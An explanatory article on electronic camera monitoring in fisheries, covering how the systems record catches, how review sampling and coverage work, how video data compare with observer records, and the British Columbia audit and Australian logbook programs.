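# Electronic camera monitoring as a substitute for human fisheries observers

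## How observers and camera systems monitor a fishing vessel

Electronic monitoring (EM) records what a fishing vessel catches and what its crew does with the catch. The vessel carries cameras, sensors and a satellite position receiver, and reviewers on shore later use the recordings to count fish and other animals. Fisheries agencies use EM alongside human observers, and sometimes in place of them. An observer is a trained person who sails with the vessel and collects the information by hand.

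Agencies want an independent record from the sea because inspectors in port can weigh only the fish that a vessel lands. They miss the discards, which crews return to the sea, alive or dead, because the fish are too small to sell or the vessel has no quota left for that species. Crews also throw back turtles, seabirds, dolphins and other bycatch (animals caught unintentionally). Discards can make up a large share of the catch, so scientists who estimate the size of a fish stock from landings alone will get it wrong, and a crew can stay within a landings limit by throwing the surplus overboard.

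Skippers keep a logbook, the legally required record of fishing activity and catch. But they can have an incentive to underreport, since recorded catch may use up a quota or help to close a season, and crews hauling gear have little time to count carefully. Gilman and Zimring (2018), in *Meeting the objectives of fisheries observer programs through electronic monitoring*, cite several studies in which logbook figures differed significantly from what observers or cameras recorded in the same fisheries.

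### What observers do, and why agencies looked for something else

Observers identify and count the catch, measure a subsample of fish on a board, note the gear and position, and record what the crew discards. Many observers also take biological samples, such as otoliths, the ear bones biologists use to determine a fish's age.

Few fishing vessels carry an observer. Most estimates of discards rest on observer programs that cover less than 1% of fishing activity, according to van Helmond, Mortensen and colleagues (2019) in *Electronic monitoring in fisheries*, a review of camera programs. Dialogue Earth's *Electronic Monitoring on fishing boats*, an explainer from about 2021, puts observer coverage of the world's fisheries below 2%. In tuna fishing, treaty bodies called regional fisheries management organizations (RFMOs) set coverage requirements. Those for the Atlantic, the eastern Pacific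 and the western and central Pacific require an observer on every trip by a purse seiner, a vessel that encircles whole schools with a net. For longliners, which set a long line of baited hooks, the two Pacific bodies require only 5% coverage, and the *Roadmap for Electronic Monitoring in RFMOs* describes fleets that struggle to reach even that. Gilman and Zimring note that errors in bycatch estimates shrink quickly as coverage rises towards 20%, and that at 5% the estimates for rarely caught species remain very uncertain.

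Cost explains much of the gap in observer coverage. A program pays observers while they wait in port for the weather to clear, and a vessel that is ready to sail may have to wait for an observer. Many boats have no spare berth, are too dangerous for a visitor, or use remote ports. Piracy has made it risky to put observers on tuna vessels in the Atlantic and Indian Oceans. One person can watch only one place at a time. Hauling a longline can take more than 12 hours, and the observer has to eat and sleep during that time and may be seasick.

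The observer also works alone among people whose income depends on what the observer records. For *'You're out there alone'*, an investigation published by the Canadian news outlet The Narwhal, Thomson (2020) interviewed 11 current or former observers from British Columbia's trawl fishery. They described threats and harassment that led them to under-report. According to the article, the result was an estimated 140 million pounds of wasted fish in just over two decades. That estimate depends on inferences about unrecorded catch, so it is much less reliable than the testimony. Gilman and Zimring add that an observer might also leave something out because of bribery or friendship with the crew.

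Even when observers are honest and tireless, crews may fish in different places or handle animals more gently because somebody is watching. Statisticians call this an observer effect. In Palau's longline fishery, trips with an observer aboard were 33% shorter than trips without one. Gilman and Zimring caution that the sample was small and that the government may not have placed its observers at random.

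### The spread of cameras

Camera monitoring of fishing vessels began in British Columbia in 1999, when crab fishers were losing gear and catch to thieves and needed a way to enforce trap limits. A trial there grew into a program covering 50 vessels and 36,000 traps. Agencies soon saw a use for the same equipment in fisheries with poor observer coverage. By 2019, van Helmond and colleagues had counted 100 trials and 12 fully implemented programs, with nine of the programs in Canada and the United States. Their review gives fleet sizes for 11 of the programs, which total about 760 vessels.

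About two years later, Dialogue Earth put the figure at about 1,000 vessels worldwide, some 600 of them in the United States, with many still only piloting the technology. Individual programs have grown since then. In Alaska's fixed-gear fishery, which uses longlines and pots, the camera pool grew from 141 vessels in 2018 to around 170 in 2020–2022. *How much is enough* (Pierre, Dunn and colleagues, 2022), a study of how much video agencies need to review, also describes a Chilean program that covers the whole industrial fleet, with a rule extending cameras to artisanal vessels of 15 to 18 meters from January 2024. The International Seafood Sustainability Foundation's *Advancing Monitoring in Tuna Fisheries* (2026) reports that EM is moving from pilot projects into regular monitoring programs in the tuna fisheries. Ocean Outcomes' *Emerging Trends in Electronic Monitoring Across East Asia*,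 however, describes uptake as slow in many regions.

### One haul, from the winch to the database

Before a vessel sails with cameras, the equipment supplier and the agency agree on a vessel monitoring plan, which specifies where each camera points and what the crew must do to keep its view clear. The Australian Fisheries Management Authority's *E-monitoring Expansion Frequently Asked Questions* describes a typical current system as three to six cameras, sensors, a control box, and a wheelhouse monitor on which the crew can check the picture.

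When the crew start the winch to begin a haul, pressure rises in the hydraulic lines and the drum that holds the net or line begins to turn. A sensor on the lines or the drum then signals the control box to start recording. On Australian vessels, the cameras run through the haul and for another 30 to 90 minutes, depending on the fishing method, while the crew sort the catch. In English and Danish trials on trawlers, the cameras ran for longer, from when the net first went into the water until the vessel was back in port. The sensor trigger saves storage and gives the crew some privacy between hauls, but it makes the whole record depend on one sensor.

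In the European trials that van Helmond and colleagues examined, a vessel usually carried four cameras. One pointed at the sorting belt and discard chute, one at the processing area, one at the net as it came in, and one at the hoppers that hold the unsorted catch. Camera settings involve a trade-off between resolution and frame rate. High resolution helps a reviewer tell species apart and measure fish, while a high frame rate makes it easier to count moving fish and notice unusual handling. Some early trials set the cameras over the discard chute to maximum resolution and got only five frames per second. Digital cameras and cheaper storage have since eased the problem. The system's position receiver logs the vessel's location about every ten seconds, whereas the satellite tracking already required on European vessels logs it every half hour to two hours.

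The control box writes video, sensor readings and positions to a hard drive, and monitoring programs that use the footage for enforcement encrypt it. At the end of the trip an inspector, a technician or the skipper removes the drive and sends it to the review center. AGAC, an association of tuna companies with purse seiners in three oceans, told Pierre and colleagues that drives generally arrived within two months of the end of a trip, although one took 15 months. It said reviewers then needed 35 days on average to extract the data. Danish trials replaced drives with uploads over the mobile network, which works if the vessel comes within range and the files are not too large.

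At the review center, software lines up the video with the positions and sensor readings on one timeline, so that a reviewer can jump to the moment the gear came up. Many reviewers are former observers. For a trawl haul they have several ways of estimating discards:

- The crew sort discards into baskets and show each basket to the camera. The reviewer counts baskets, at 22 to 25 kilograms for a full one.
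- The reviewer counts fish directly as they pass along the sorting belt, which leaves the crew's routine alone but works poorly for large mixed catches.
- The crew lay out individual fish on the belt after sorting, so that the reviewer can count each one.

Reviewers measure length against a colored tape beside the belt or a digital grid laid over the image, then convert length to weight with a standard formula. The resulting EM data record the species, numbers, sizes and fates of the catch for each haul. If someone disputes an entry, the raw footage can be checked for as long as the agency keeps it, which is generally six months at AFMA.

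The time needed to review footage depends almost entirely on what reviewers are looking for. Reviewers looking for porpoises in gillnets, which are large and appear in a nearly empty picture, played the video at 10 to 12 times normal speed. A Scottish team that tried to identify every fish and invertebrate discarded on a week-long trawler trip took three months to analyze the footage. In Alaska's fixed-gear fishery, an hour of catch handling took between 25 minutes and two and a quarter hours to review in 2020. Review was slowest for cod caught on longlines, where the catch was more varied and the crew hauled over the stern, which gave the camera a side view and bad light at night. Software that identifies and counts fish, discussed in a later section, could shorten all of these reviews.

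### Three ways to use the footage

Watching everything is rarely affordable, so the design of a program turns on what the video is for.

In a logbook audit, the skipper's logbook remains the main record. Reviewers examine a random sample of hauls, commonly 10% to 20% in the European trials, and compare their counts with the skipper's entries. If the two agree within a set tolerance, the agency accepts the logbook for the whole fleet and leaves the rest of the footage unwatched. If they disagree, it orders more review, and some programs charge the extra cost to the skipper who filed the bad records. Because skippers do not know which hauls the reviewers will pick, they have a reason to fill in every entry properly. The British Columbia program in the next section depends on this. Audits need logbooks that are mostly right to begin with. Where logbooks are poor across a fleet, Pierre and colleagues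 advise using the video as the data source until the logbooks improve.

In a census review, reviewers watch the footage of all fishing activity, and the video supplies the catch record. Agencies choose a census for pilot projects, where they are still learning what the cameras can record, and for protected species, where a single missed animal matters. AGAC uses one to check whether crews release sharks and turtles safely. Alaska's fixed-gear fishery uses a cheaper hybrid, in which reviewers watch about a third of the hauls on randomly selected trips and the agency uses those counts directly as data, without auditing a logbook.

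Maximized retention avoids the need to count fish on video. The crew keep nearly all of the catch, people at the dock sort and weigh it, and reviewers use the footage only to confirm that nothing went overboard on the way. This suits midwater trawls, whose catch arrives on deck in bulk and is the hardest kind for a reviewer to count. An early outline from the US Pacific Fishery Management Council, *Electric Monitoring Strawmen for Consideration* (2013), allowed only non-selective discards, meaning that crews could not pick out the fish they did not want, and held the vessel accountable for any discard, whatever its cause. Reviewers can work fast when they only need to spot discards, and on a Dutch freezer trawler they checked for them at up to 16 times normal speed. The drawback is that the vessel fills part of its hold with fish it may not be able to sell.

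### What coverage means

A claim of "100% camera coverage" can mean that every vessel has cameras, that the cameras recorded every haul, or that somebody reviewed every haul. These are separate shares, and the share of a fleet's fishing that anyone has independently checked is their product:

coverage = vessels fitted × activity recorded × activity reviewed

If every vessel in a fleet has cameras, equipment faults leave 5% of the fishing activity unrecorded, and reviewers watch a random 10% of the rest, coverage is 100% × 95% × 10% = 9.5%. A 5% loss is realistic, since camera malfunctions left 4.6% of the hours at sea unrecorded in a trial on longliners in Solomon Islands. If some vessels fish far more than others, the first term should be the share of fishing done by vessels with cameras, not their share of the fleet.

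Programs that review the same share of fishing activity can differ in quality. A program that puts cameras on only a tenth of the vessels and reviews all of their footage also reaches 9.5%, but the other vessels fish unmonitored, and the crews with cameras know they are being watched. If every vessel has cameras and hauls are chosen at random for review, crews cannot limit their good behavior to the hauls that will be checked. For this reason, the Pew Charitable Trusts (2020) recommend fitting cameras to the whole fleet, and say that programs then usually review a random sample. This approach works only if the missing 5% of footage is lost by accident, because a crew that can choose when the camera fails can avoid recording particular hauls.

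Rarer events require a larger sample to estimate with the same precision. Suppose an agency reviews a random share *r* of all hauls, and *N* animals of some species are caught in a season, each in a different haul. The agency estimates the total by dividing the number it finds by *r*. The typical error of that estimate, as a fraction of the true total (its coefficient of variation), is the square root of (1 − *r*) / (*rN*). For a species caught 2,000 times a season, reviewing about half a percent of hauls gives an error of 30%. For a species caught 20 times, the same precision requires reviewing about 36% of hauls.

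In a simulation of Pacific tuna fisheries, Pierre and colleagues found that required review rates rose steeply for rarely caught species. Concentrating review on particular areas or seasons helped with common species but did little for rare ones spread over a wide area. They also cite a simulation of a groundfish fishery in the US Northeast, in which a review rate of at least 35% was needed to bring the error for every species considered down to 30% in an example year. Reviewers can save effort by reviewing fewer trips or less of each trip, and *Designing EM reviewing rates for WCPFC fisheries*, a study for the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission, treats these as separate choices.

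### How camera data compare with observer data

The usual test is to put an observer and a camera system on the same vessel and compare their records afterwards. Gilman and Zimring point out that the two methods may agree and both be wrong, and that where they differ, only a third measurement, such as the weight landed in port, can show which was more accurate.

In two trials, observers and video reviewers agreed well on the main catch. On two longliners in Solomon Islands, over four trips and 199 sets (a set is one deployment and retrieval of the gear), they identified the same species for 94% of the catch. They also agreed well on how many animals came up, which ones were dead, and what the crew kept. On two tuna purse seiners in the Atlantic, over 103 sets, the reviewers' estimates of total catch per set were about 5% below the observers'. They agreed less well on the split between tuna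 species, with reviewers attributing significantly more of the catch to skipjack and less to bigeye. Reviewers also counted fewer sharks on all four trips. A later study of purse seiners also found fewer sharks and billfish on video, and its authors suspected that crews handled these animals in corners of the deck that the cameras covered badly.

Small fish are hard to count on video in every kind of fishery. Dutch reviewers watching the normal sorting routine on bottom trawlers significantly undercounted discarded sole shorter than 24 centimeters, but their counts of larger sole matched the records made on board. A Danish study found that reviewers tended to underestimate discards of smaller fish by 32%. Reviewers also confuse similar-looking species, such as long-snouted and short-snouted lancetfish, or a few cod with similar fish in a large mixed catch.

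Crews can make video counts much more accurate by arranging the catch for the camera. When Dutch fishers laid out their undersized sole on the belt in front of the camera, the video counts agreed very closely with the counts on board. This added three minutes per haul. Doing the same for every species covered by the European ban on discarding would have added more than 12 hours to a trip, so the method works best where a program needs to count only a few species.

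Animals that never reach the deck are harder to identify on video. Longline crews often cut sharks and unwanted fish loose in the water, and a reviewer watching footage shot from above may be able to name only the genus or family, and often cannot judge the animal's size or whether it was alive. In the Hawaii longline fishery, fish released in the water have been the most difficult part of the catch to detect on video. However, a well-placed camera can also record animals that the crew misses. Porpoises tangled in gillnets often drop out as the net leaves the water, and in a Danish trial, a camera pointed at that spot recorded carcasses that the fishers, busy on deck, had not noticed.

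Cameras also log the time and position of each animal that comes up on a longline, which a single observer can hardly do, and they film several parts of the vessel at once. Reviewers of the footage can also be more exact than an observer who takes shortcuts. On one Solomon Islands trip, the observer recorded 27 hooks between floats for every set, while the reviewer counted set by set and got an average of 22.4.

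In their review, van Helmond and colleagues counted nine European studies designed to judge EM as a monitoring tool, eight of which concluded that it was effective compared with the alternatives. But the people who assess this technology often have ties to it. One of van Helmond's co-authors worked for Archipelago Marine Research, the company whose systems all the European trials used at first, and Gilman and Zimring worked for The Nature Conservancy, an environmental organization that runs camera projects in the Pacific. Their reports of specific failures are more persuasive than the rest of their evidence because those reports go against their interests.

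Cameras capture some information poorly or not at all. On the Solomon Islands longliners, observer and reviewer agreed on the sex of about 76% of male sharks and 53% of females, and reviewers seldom tried to determine the sex of other fish. Determining age requires an otolith and genetic work requires tissue, neither of which a camera can collect. Gilman and Zimring reviewed the forms that observers fill in on Pacific tuna vessels and found 101 items that camera systems of the time could not collect. Many were details of gear and equipment, and an inspector could note 45 of the 101 at the dock before departure. Better-placed cameras, extra sensors or new inventions might eventually supply 70, though some of the inventions, such as a probe that reads an animal's sex from its hormones, did not yet exist. *Capability of a pilot fisheries electronic monitoring system*, a study of one such system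 in use, similarly found that the system missed 64 of 101 items that mattered for research and enforcement, and that most of the missing items could be recovered with repositioned or additional cameras, more sensors and a cooperative crew.

Only three items on Gilman and Zimring's list could not be collected by either a dock inspector or likely improvements in the equipment: tissue samples, the maturity of the animal's gonads, and details of other vessels that take on catch at sea. Gilman and Zimring suggest that crews could collect the first two, but a crew's choice of which fish to sample is not independent. Samplers in port handle only the fish that the vessel kept, so an agency that needs the age or maturity of discarded fish still has to send somebody to sea or trust the crew to bring back samples.

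## British Columbia: checking logbooks against a random sample of the video

### From crab traps to rockfish

The crab fishers who adopted cameras in 1999 wanted to stop theft and hold one another to a trap limit, neither of which required counting the catch. British Columbia's hook-and-line groundfish fleet had the harder problem of counting the fish it threw back. The fleet uses lines and traps to catch fish that live near the seabed, chiefly halibut, sablefish, rockfish, lingcod and dogfish (a small shark). Until 2006, each license allowed a vessel to keep only some of these. Vessels with sablefish licenses had to throw back rockfish, usually dead, and vessels with rockfish licenses threw back sablefish. Inspectors checked the landings, but nobody had reliable figures for the discards.

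According to *Monitoring bycatch* (Stanley, McElderry and colleagues, 2009), the industry itself asked for a change. Fishers could see conservation rules tightening, and in May 2001 the commercial sectors published a discussion paper that proposed combining their fishing rights to reduce bycatch. They also wanted individual transferable quotas, which give each vessel a share of the allowed catch of each species and let it sell or lease that share. The prospect of these quotas encouraged the fleet to reform, as did the threat of losing its fishery if it didn't address bycatch.

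Putting an observer on every trip would have cost too much for a fleet in which many boats carried only one or two people. Cameras looked workable after a 2002 trial on 19 halibut vessels, in which total catch estimates from video and from observers agreed within 2%. From 2004 to 2006, a subcommittee of fishers and government managers designed a monitoring program, with advice from the camera company Archipelago Marine Research. It spent much of its meeting time on the rules for scoring a logbook against the video. The program began in spring 2006, and by the 2008/09 fishing year 210 vessels carried the equipment.

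Fishers had a commercial reason to want strict checks on one another. A vessel fishing for halibut also hooks yelloweye rockfish, and under the new system it needs quota to cover them. That quota has a price only if fishers believe their competitors cannot secretly throw the fish back, as Stanley, Olsen and Fedoruk (2009) point out in *Independent Validation of the Accuracy of Yelloweye Rockfish Catch Estimates*.

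### The audit, step by step

Cameras film the side of the vessel during every haul. The skipper records in the logbook the time, position and gear of each haul, and how many fish of each species the crew kept or discarded. When the vessel lands, an independent dockside observer weighs the catch, counts the fish of each non-target quota species, and collects the logbook and hard drive. A contractor then checks the sensor data for the whole trip to confirm that the logbook lists every haul and the vessel stayed out of closed areas.

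Within two weeks of the landing, the contractor randomly selects about a tenth of the trip's hauls, and a reviewer counts everything that came up in them on the video. The sample is one haul for trips of up to 14 hauls, two for trips of 15 to 24, and three for trips of 25 to 34. The skipper has already handed in the logbook, so nobody can adjust the entries after learning which hauls were selected.

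The contractor scores each comparison from 0 to 10. Gravelle (2015), in *Validation of Catch Estimates for Select Species*, a master's thesis on the program, gives the scale:

| Score | Difference, if fewer than 30 fish | Difference, if 30 fish or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0–2% |
| 9 | 1–3 fish | 2–10% |
| 8 | 4–6 fish | 10–20% |
| 7 | 7–9 fish | 20–30% |
| 5 | 10–12 fish | 30–40% |
| 3 | 13–15 fish | 40–50% |
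| 0 | more than 15 fish | more than 50% |

If a skipper logged 20 rockfish and the reviewer counted 25, the difference of five would earn an 8. The scale is lenient with small counts, so a skipper who left out all three lingcod the reviewer saw would still get a 9.

Reviewers mostly score the species that a skipper has a reason to hide. On a halibut trip, the skipper wants to land halibut but may have to buy quota for rockfish, so reviewers score the rockfish count but not the count of retained halibut. The program also requires crews to keep every rockfish, a rule called maximized retention, because reviewers cannot reliably tell some rockfish species apart on video and most rockfish die after capture anyway. The dockside observer then sorts them by species.

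A crew could still log its rockfish honestly and then dump them, use them as bait or sell them illegally before reaching the dock. To detect this, the contractor compares the number of fish logged as kept with the number landed. Comparing weights would not work, because the average weight of a yelloweye varies widely from trip to trip. The dockside result also counts toward the rating that determines how much of a skipper's video is reviewed, according to *Catch Shares & Monitoring Systems* (2011), a guide from the Environmental Defense Fund.

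If the trip passes, the logbook becomes the official record for all its hauls. If the trip fails badly enough, based on the vessel's scores for that trip and for the year, the case goes to a government review board. The board talks to the fisher and looks at the vessel's audit history. It can accept the logbook, issue a warning or correct the entries. It can also order a review of all the trip's footage at the fisher's expense and use the result in place of the logbook. It can require the vessel to carry an observer on later trips, again at the fisher's expense. In some cases it recommends legal action.

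These rules were still in force in June 2026. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *The commercial groundfish integration program* specifies the same 10% audit and possible full review at the skipper's expense. Crews must also hold each fish in front of a measuring board, in view of the camera, before releasing it, so that the department can identify the species and account for legal-sized fish that die after release.

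### Why the program reviews only a tenth

The program's designers would have preferred to review all the footage, but the cost would have made fishing uneconomical for many vessels. Archipelago Marine Research (2011), citing Stanley and others (2011), put the cost of the audit at about Can$200 per day at sea, or 3% of the value of the landed catch. Replacing the audit with a full review would raise the cost by about 150%, and replacing it with observers would raise it by about 300%. That works out at about Can$500 a day for full review and Can$800 for observers, or about 7.5% and 12% of the landed value. Archipelago sells these services, but its audit figure is consistent with the program's total cost, which Stanley, Olsen and Fedoruk put at about Can$2.6 million a year, or roughly Can$225 a day for a fleet that spends 11,500 days a year at sea.

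Reviewing all of the video would cost less than ten times as much as reviewing a tenth of it. Pierre and colleagues put review at 34% of the British Columbia program's cost, or Can$68 of the Can$200 a day. At the same price per haul, watching the other nine-tenths would add more than Can$600 a day, twice the increase in Archipelago's figures. This is probably because somebody has to screen the data from every trip, however little of the video a reviewer watches.

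Individual quotas gave the designers another reason to use the logbook as the main record. The department needs to know what each vessel caught on each trip, and a reviewer who has watched one haul out of 14 can say little about the other 13. The logbook covers all 14, and one haul can show whether the skipper is keeping it properly. In *Monitoring bycatch*, Stanley and colleagues compare the audit to the radar traps police use to discourage speeding. That comparison leaves out the other checks on the logbook. In *The BC Groundfish EM Experience in Relation to Data Quality*, Stanley and Gravelle consider that the program would miss its minimum objectives if it lacked any one of the cameras, the dockside counts, the logbooks or the rule on keeping rockfish.

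### The chance of getting caught

If reviewers draw 10% of hauls at random, the chance that they skip any particular haul is 0.9. The chance that they skip all of *k* misreported hauls is about 0.9 multiplied by itself *k* times, so:

chance of examining at least one misreported haul ≈ 1 − 0.9^*k*

This gives 10% for one misreported haul, 41% for five and 65% for ten. The exact figure depends on trip length. On a 30-haul trip with three hauls reviewed and five misreported, the chance of missing all five is 25/30 × 24/29 × 23/28, or about 57%, so the chance of examining at least one is about 43%. Because at least one haul is reviewed on every trip, short trips get closer scrutiny. A single misreported haul has a 20% chance of review on a five-haul trip and a 7% chance on a 14-haul trip.

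The chance of being caught rises with each haul a skipper misreports. In 2011/12 the average vessel made about 93 hauls, and a skipper who misreported 19 of them, or one in five, would have had about an 86% chance of having at least one reviewed. But a reviewer can still pass a misreported haul if the fish are hard to see or the difference between the logbook and the video is small enough to score well. If only half of the misreported hauls would fail when reviewed, the chance of catching a skipper who misreported five hauls falls from 41% to 23%.

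Whether these odds deter a skipper from misreporting depends on the penalty. A skipper would lose nothing by cheating if the department only corrected the entry for the reviewed haul, but one who fails the audit may also have to pay for a full review of the video and an observer on the next trip. For an average trip of about nine days, at Archipelago's prices, the review would cost roughly Can$2,700 extra and the observer another Can$5,400. A skipper who expects both penalties and misreports one haul has a 10% chance of losing Can$8,100, an expected cost of Can$810. That was the landed value of 180 kilograms of yelloweye at the 2009 price of Can$4.50 a kilogram. These figures are rough, and the board does not always impose either penalty.

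A fixed penalty deters less as a skipper cheats more, because each additional misreported haul adds less to the chance of getting caught. Full review counteracts this, because when one haul fails the check, reviewers watch the whole trip and find the other misreported hauls too, and the skipper loses the gain from all of them.

A single serious event is much harder to deter. If a skipper with no rockfish quota hits a dense school once a season and throws the fish back without logging them, there is about a 90% chance that nobody watches the video of that haul. To make this unprofitable, the penalty must exceed ten times the gain, which the owner of a one-person boat may be unable to pay. The dockside count does not help, because unlogged discards create no mismatch between the logbook and the landed catch. The scores also leave out some animals. Gravelle's list of scored catch contains dogfish,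 halibut, lingcod, rockfish and sablefish, so a skipper loses no points for failing to log a drowned albatross.

### Testing the catch totals

Managers also worried about small, regular cheating within the tolerances. A skipper could log 5% too few fish, then dump another 5% before landing, and pass both checks. If the whole fleet did this, the true catch would exceed the reported catch by 10% or more.

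Stanley and colleagues looked for such a gap in the yelloweye rockfish catch from April 2008 to March 2009, a year with 1,274 trips. They estimated the catch from the audit's video counts, without using the logbooks. For each sector of the fleet, they multiplied the average number of yelloweye per reviewed haul by the total number of hauls. They resampled the counts 1,000 times to find the margin of error. Reviewers had watched 12% of all hauls, slightly more than the target because of the one-haul minimum.

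The video estimates closely matched the logbook and dockside totals for the whole coast and for each of the two management regions. They were noticeably lower than the official counts in two sectors, by 13% for halibut vessels and 19% for dogfish vessels in inside waters. Managers had feared the opposite, that the official counts would be too low. But the margin of error was about 30% in either direction, so this test alone could not rule out a 10% shortfall in the official counts.

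Two direct comparisons are stronger evidence against widespread, deliberate undercounting of yelloweye. On the reviewed hauls, the total in the logbooks matched the total on video, and across the whole year the number logged matched the number landed. Fishers on the design team had predicted that nobody would risk failing the audit for a few fish, because it was hard enough to pass honestly.

Gravelle applied the same method to four other species, using 1,028 trips from 2011/12, and concluded that the program produced good catch information in most cases. The tolerances still allow some errors, as with bocaccio, another rockfish that crews must keep. Crews threw back seven of the 322 bocaccio that reviewers saw. The logbooks recorded none of the seven, though the effect on the total catch was only about 2%.

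All of these estimates depend on footage going missing only by accident. The share of trips that fell short of the 10% target dropped from 15% in the first year to 9% in the third and 5% by 2011/12. That year, reviewers could not use 104 of the 2,023 hauls they drew and replaced them with others from the same trips. Gravelle judged that in about half of the 104, a crew could have deliberately caused the problem, such as a gap in the data or a dirty lens, although most of the vessels involved had only one such haul.

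The program's evaluators had ties to it. Richard Stanley worked for the fisheries department and supervised Gravelle's thesis. Howard McElderry of Archipelago, which ran the audits, co-wrote *Monitoring bycatch* and commented on the thesis before publication.

### How much footage is enough

By 2009 the industry and the department, which paid about 75% and 25% of the program's cost, were asking whether reviewing 5% of hauls would be enough, particularly for skippers with a good record. Cutting the rate from 10% to 5% would lower the chance of examining at least one of five misreported hauls from 41% to 23%. It would also widen the margin of error on the yelloweye estimate from about 30% to more than 40%. Stanley, Olsen and Fedoruk thought the lower rate was safe to try because the video estimate would remain unbiased and could show whether logbook totals were drifting from the true catch.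 With such a wide margin of error, however, only a large drift would be noticeable. The standard rate is still 10%. Australia's program also reviews at least 10% of each boat's hauls, with a minimum of one a month, according to EM4Fish's *Australia’s Perspectives on the Benefits of Electronic Monitoring*.

For agencies that must estimate the catch from video alone, the Pacific simulation by Pierre and colleagues puts numbers on the gap between common and rare species. The table shows the share of longline footage that reviewers would need to watch for a typical error of 30% or 10%, first with hauls drawn at random from the whole fishery, then with the draw divided among large blocks of ocean:

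| Catch | 30% error, whole fishery | 30% error, by block | 10% error, whole fishery | 10% error, by block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellowfin tuna | 8% | 1% | 26% | 4% |
| Porbeagle shark | 9–12% | 3–4% | 38–90% | 11–27% |
| Turtles | 76–99% | 9–95% | 95–99% | 84–99% |
| Black-footed albatross | 99% | 91% | 99% | 95% |

The ranges are wide because they cover different assumptions about how many hauls catch none of the species. Pierre and colleagues had only catch totals for large areas and took those assumptions from other studies, so the exact percentages matter less than the contrast between tuna and albatross. Reviewing a tenth of the footage is ample for a rough estimate of the main catch.

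Recommendations for a single minimum rate therefore depend on what the agency wants to count. The Nature Conservancy's *Accurately estimating catch* (2025) recommends independent monitoring of the whole fleet, with random review of at least 20% of fishing activity. Pierre and colleagues suggest a random baseline of 5% everywhere, to detect unexpected changes in a fishery, with heavier review wherever the agency has a specific concern. If a sample turns up something worrying, an agency with cameras on every vessel can also review more of the stored footage, whereas it can't send an observer on a trip that has already ended.

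## Australia: what fishers reported before and after cameras

Australia's federal fisheries allow a comparison of what skippers reported before and after cameras became mandatory in July 2015, because skippers had the same duty to log discards and any contact with protected animals in both periods. In British Columbia, nobody could measure how much the audit changed what skippers recorded, because there were no reliable discard figures from before the cameras.

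### Cameras in place of observers

The Australian Fisheries Management Authority (AFMA) manages the federal fisheries, which generally begin three nautical miles offshore. It first considered cameras in 2005, after allegations that boats were catching endangered Australian sea lions in gillnets, which are walls of mesh that entangle fish. AFMA's *Australia's Electronic Monitoring Program*, a history from the program's eighth year, describes about seven years of trials on gillnetters, tuna longliners, prawn trawlers and other vessels. Some trials had both cameras and observers on the same vessel.

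From 1 July 2015, the busier vessels in four fisheries had to carry cameras. Government researchers have since studied two of these fisheries in detail. Longliners in the Eastern Tuna and Billfish Fishery catch tuna, swordfish and marlin off the east coast, and gillnetters in the south-east catch mainly gummy shark, a small shark sold for food. A longliner needs cameras once it has fished more than 30 days in the current or previous season, and a gillnetter after 50 days (Emery, Noriega and colleagues, *Changes in logbook reporting by commercial fishers*, 2019).

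AFMA gave one contractor, the Asia-Pacific arm of Archipelago Marine Research, the sole right to supply and maintain the equipment and review the footage. The reviewers aim to audit 10% of each vessel's hauls, much as in British Columbia. In the zones that protect sea lions, they check every gillnet haul for protected animals, as Emery, Noriega and colleagues explain in *Measuring congruence between electronic monitoring and logbook data* (2019). After each reviewed trip, AFMA sends the license holder a report on how well the logbook matched the video.

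In its early years the Australian audit had no scoring scale, no pass mark and no general penalty for a bad logbook. AFMA was still considering these in 2018, and Emery and colleagues urged it to adopt them. The one exception was that a longline operator who releases a southern bluefin tuna that is not "alive and vigorous" must carry and pay for an observer on later trips.

AFMA withdrew its observers from the Australian waters of both fisheries when the cameras came in. In September 2017 it sent some back to the gillnet, hook and trap sector, mainly to collect samples for determining fish age. The tuna fishery gets its samples from fish landed in port. AFMA (2026) reports that its observers still spent 1,765 days at sea across the federal fisheries in 2025.

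### Logbooks from eight years

Emery and colleagues compared logbooks from the six financial years before cameras were introduced, 2009/10 to 2014/15, with those from the first two years after. They used only vessels that had fished in all eight years, so that boats joining or leaving the fleet could not distort the result. That left 28 of 66 longliners and 16 of 59 gillnetters. For the gillnetters, they used only data from Bass Strait, between Tasmania and the mainland, because fishing closures in other waters had changed where boats fished.

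The researchers divided the number of animals logged by the amount of gear used, then tested whether the average rate had changed. They sorted the fish into target species, byproduct (other species that crews usually keep) and bycatch (here, species that crews usually throw back). The table gives the average rates per 1,000 hooks for longlines and per 1,000 meters of net for gillnets.

| Logged catch | Before cameras | With cameras | Statistically significant change? |
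|---|---|---|---|
| Longline: target species kept | 19.3 | 19.7 | No |
| Longline: target species discarded | 0.70 | 1.37 | Yes |
| Longline: byproduct discarded | 0.39 | 0.93 | Yes |
| Longline: bycatch discarded | 3.1 | 6.9 | Yes |
| Longline: turtles | 0.002 | 0.012 | Yes |
| Longline: seabirds | 0.0006 | 0.0054 | Yes |
| Gillnet: gummy shark kept | 12.7 | 14.6 | No |
| Gillnet: gummy shark discarded | 0.07 | 0.19 | Yes |
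| Gillnet: bycatch discarded | 2.2 | 2.0 | No |
| Gillnet: seals and sea lions | 0.0001 | 0.0012 | Yes |
| Gillnet: dolphins | 0.0002 | 0.0022 | Yes |

After the cameras were installed, longline skippers logged about twice as many discards, while the catch they kept hardly changed. Reports of protected animals rose sixfold for turtles, ninefold for seabirds, and more than tenfold for dolphins and for seals and sea lions. Gillnetters logged one dolphin for every 5,000 kilometers of net before the cameras and one for about every 450 kilometers afterwards. Reports of protected sharks, which had always been more common, did not rise in either fishery.

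The direction of these changes is more certain than their size because the animals are so rare. The 99% confidence interval for the rise in seabird reports runs from almost zero to about 0.009 per 1,000 hooks, which is nearly twice the estimate.

### More animals, or more honest logbooks?

Emery and colleagues used the landed catch to check whether logged discards had risen because there were more fish in the water. Fishers must have the weight of their landed quota fish independently verified, so they had little room to misreport what they kept, with or without cameras. If tuna had become more plentiful, the logged catch of kept tuna should have risen too. It stayed level, while discards rose from about 3.6% to 7% of the number kept.

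The check cannot detect a change in the reasons for discarding, such as crews no longer keeping a species because its price has fallen. Longliners began keeping fewer sharks and escolar, an oily deep-water fish, probably because of the market. But the kept catch of these bycatch species fell by only 0.31 per 1,000 hooks, while logged discards of them rose by 3.8. A switch from selling to discarding could therefore explain at most about 8% of the rise.

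Tuna landings are also a poor guide to how many turtles or albatrosses were near the boats. Emery and colleagues argue that turtles, seabirds and dolphins breed too slowly for their populations to multiply within a year or two. The animals could still have moved into the fishing grounds, but it would be a strange coincidence if several unrelated groups had done so just as camera monitoring began.

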